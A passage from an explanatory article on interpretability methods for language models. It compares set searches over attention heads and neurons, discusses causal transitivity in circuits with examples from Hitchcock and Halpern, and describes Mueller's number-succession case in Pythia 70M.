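Searching for heads jointly improves on ranking them individually by about 7 to 10 per cent in every row. Greedy search does slightly better than joint search where Yan and colleagues could run it, but on GPT-2 medium it takes 229 times as long. With 10 per cent of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, in their results, the ranking scored 0.450 and the joint search 0.366, which contradicts their claim that their method beats the ranking for all models and set sizes.

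The methods also choose different heads. In GPT-2 small, on a second dataset, the heads chosen by the joint search had an overlap of 0.64 with the greedy choices and only 0.44 with the ranking's, where 1 means identical sets. A ranking can therefore come close to the best score with many heads that the joint search did not choose.

For MLP neurons, the joint search's reported scores were much higher than the ranking's. With up to 10 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 small, the joint search scored 1,320 and the ranking 127. With up to 5 per cent in GPT-2 medium, the scores were 68 million and 103. These numbers should be interpreted cautiously, because a ratio of probabilities has no upper limit and becomes very large as its denominator approaches zero. A few sentences on which the altered model almost rules out one continuation could dominate the average. The scores for factual recall are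 even harder to interpret, because the printed formula is a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, yet the reported values reach about 21,000.

When Yan and colleagues searched over heads and neurons together, even very small selected sets consisted almost entirely of neurons. By their count, GPT-2 medium has 24,576 neurons and only 384 heads, and the neurons' combined effect is also much stronger. The researchers therefore treated all the neurons in a layer as one component. On simple arithmetic prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", the search then selected eight heads and two whole MLP layers from LLaMA-13B. Whether heads appear to matter thus depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the MLP layers. The "neurons" are also a debatable unit, because they are the coordinates of each layer's output to the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary.

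A high-scoring set is also different from a minimal cause. The search looks for one set of a chosen size with a large average effect, and it does not show how many other sets would do as well. For the nine heads with S = 5, 126 sets tie for best. This search would find none of them, because nine identical heads with identical starting weights would all leave the set together. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but near-ties could make the choice of heads arbitrary.

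### A chain whose links hold

Sets deal with components that act side by side, but components can also act in sequence. In a sequence, A can matter to B, and B to the answer, without A mattering to the answer. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses an example by Ned Hall, which Mueller applies to networks. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked if there had been no boulder, and would have died if they had not ducked. Yet the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

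Lewis's original theory treated any such chain as causation, which helped it handle cases of preemption. In one of Hitchcock's examples, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot, but it does depend on the bullet in flight, and the bullet depends on the shot. Following the chain correctly counts the trainee's shot as a cause of the death, but the same method gives the wrong answer about the boulder.

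Two small circuits illustrate the difference. In the relay circuit from the discussion of actual causation, head P switches on a relay R, and a backup B takes over if P is inactive. In the boulder circuit, head A writes −3 into L, a later head D responds to A by writing 3, and the rest of the network adds 1.

| Intervention on the clean prompt | L in the relay circuit | L in the boulder circuit |
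|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the later head (R or D) | −2 | −2 |
| Remove the earlier head (P or A) | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the earlier head, freeze B or D at its clean value | −2 | 4 |

In both circuits the earlier head controls the later one, and removing the later one breaks the behaviour. Only the last row shows that P contributes to the success and A does not. Hitchcock says an "active route" connects the trainee's shot to the death, because the death depends on that shot when we hold fixed the fact that the supervisor did not shoot. No comparable choice of what to hold fixed makes the hiker's survival depend on the boulder. Freezing therefore handles preemption without assuming that causation is transitive.

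Large graded effects at each step of a chain do not guarantee a large total effect either. A has a large effect on D, and D has a large effect on L, but A's total effect on L is 0 because its direct contribution of −3 cancels the 3 it produces through D.

### When a chain is safe

Halpern (2016), in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, describes another case in which each link of a causal chain holds but the last event does not depend on the first. A dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb goes off. The bite changed how he pressed the detonator, and the explosion depended on his pressing it, but he would have pressed it without the bite. Similarly, head A in a network might raise a later head's output from 4 to 5 when the behaviour requires only an output above 0. Removing the later head breaks the behaviour, but removing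 A only lowers the later head's output to 4, which is still enough.

Halpern's conditions apply to but-for causes in a single context. Suppose that B depends on A and the outcome depends on B. The outcome then depends on A if there is some alternative value of A for which both of these hold:

- Setting A to that value changes B to some value b′.
- Setting A to that value and B to b′ together changes the outcome.

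These conditions are both necessary and sufficient, but checking them saves no work. Once A has its new value, B already equals b′, so the second test gives the same result as changing A alone and observing the outcome.

A second pair of conditions can guarantee the result without that experiment. For every value that B can take, some value of A must produce it, and B must lie on every causal path from A to the outcome. The dog bite violates the first condition because the button gets pressed whether or not the dog bites. The boulder violates the second because it affects the hiker's survival directly as well as through his ducking. Chains that violate these conditions may still be transitive, since effects along separate paths do not have to cancel.

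Mueller argues that networks will rarely meet either set of conditions. Many neurons influence B at once, so A alone is unlikely to determine B's value. A neuron can also affect another neuron two layers later through every neuron in the layer between them, and the number of paths grows exponentially with distance. B would have to be a bottleneck for all of A's influence. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is such a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret easily, and there is no particular reason to expect single heads or neurons to be bottlenecks.

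The argument about paths is sound, but it concerns conditions that transitivity does not require. The argument about many neurons relies on too strict a reading of Halpern's first pair of conditions. Halpern holds the context fixed, so on a given prompt A only has to shift B enough while the rest of the network computes as usual. Mueller's points show that researchers can't assume transitivity in a network, but not how often it fails. For any two components, researchers can determine whether it fails on a given prompt by noising the earlier one and measuring L.

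### Number succession in Pythia 70M

Local links can be worth finding even when the chain does not reach the output. Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Mueller, had mapped how the 70-million-parameter Pythia model predicts "4" after a numbered list that has reached 3. Their circuit of sparse autoencoder features combined two mechanisms, one that copies earlier parts of a list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism involved a succession feature in layer 3 that had no inputs in the circuit, so the circuit did not explain how the model computes that feature.

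Mueller reran the search with one change. The target was now the activation of the succession feature instead of the probability of the next token. This revealed a chain of earlier features:

| Layer | Features for numbers | Features for commas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | particular numbers | all commas |
| 1 | sequences of numbers in any order | commas within lists of numbers |
| 2 | increasing sequences | commas and items in number lists |

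The succession feature therefore seems to respond mainly to numbers rather than to ordered lists in general. The search also found features for citations containing a number, which may reflect the texts in the dataset more than counting.

The evidence is a single case, which Mueller calls an anecdote. Mueller labelled the features by hand. Because there were nearly 600,000 features to search, the method estimated each feature's effect from gradients instead of ablating each one separately. The result also does not show why the original circuit left these features out. Their effects on the next token might have cancelled, as in the boulder circuit, or might have fallen below the cut-off.

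Keeping every local link would make a circuit too large to understand. Mueller suggests using more varied datasets, so that features relevant to only a few inputs drop out. The resulting explanation should then be tested on inputs that differ from those datasets in controlled ways. Mueller also recommends reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about only the two nodes it joins, unless a bottleneck justifies a broader claim.

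### Choosing what to measure

The choice between sets, graded effects and local links depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| What would have to change to stop or restore the behaviour? | The outcome after changing sets of components |
| How much does each component add to the model's preference? | Graded effects on the logit difference, with joint tests for saturation |
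| How does the network build an intermediate feature? | Local links, with that feature as the target |
| Does an early component affect the answer? | The outcome after changing that component, with everything later free to respond |

Mueller thinks it may be enough to keep the components that directly affect the output when editing or pruning a model. Predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs also requires some of the local links. Mueller suggests that missing causes may partly explain why editing the components with the largest measured effects is often not the best way to change a model's behaviour.

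Graded effects can also let a researcher find a set in far fewer runs. With the nine heads, a researcher could measure each head's effect on L, remove heads from largest effect to smallest until the answer changes, then put each removed head back in turn to check that the set needs it. This takes 18 runs, whereas testing every smaller set first would take 255 runs before the first set of five. The ordered search finds only one of the 126 causes, and it could miss a head that ranks too low because its effect saturates or cancels.
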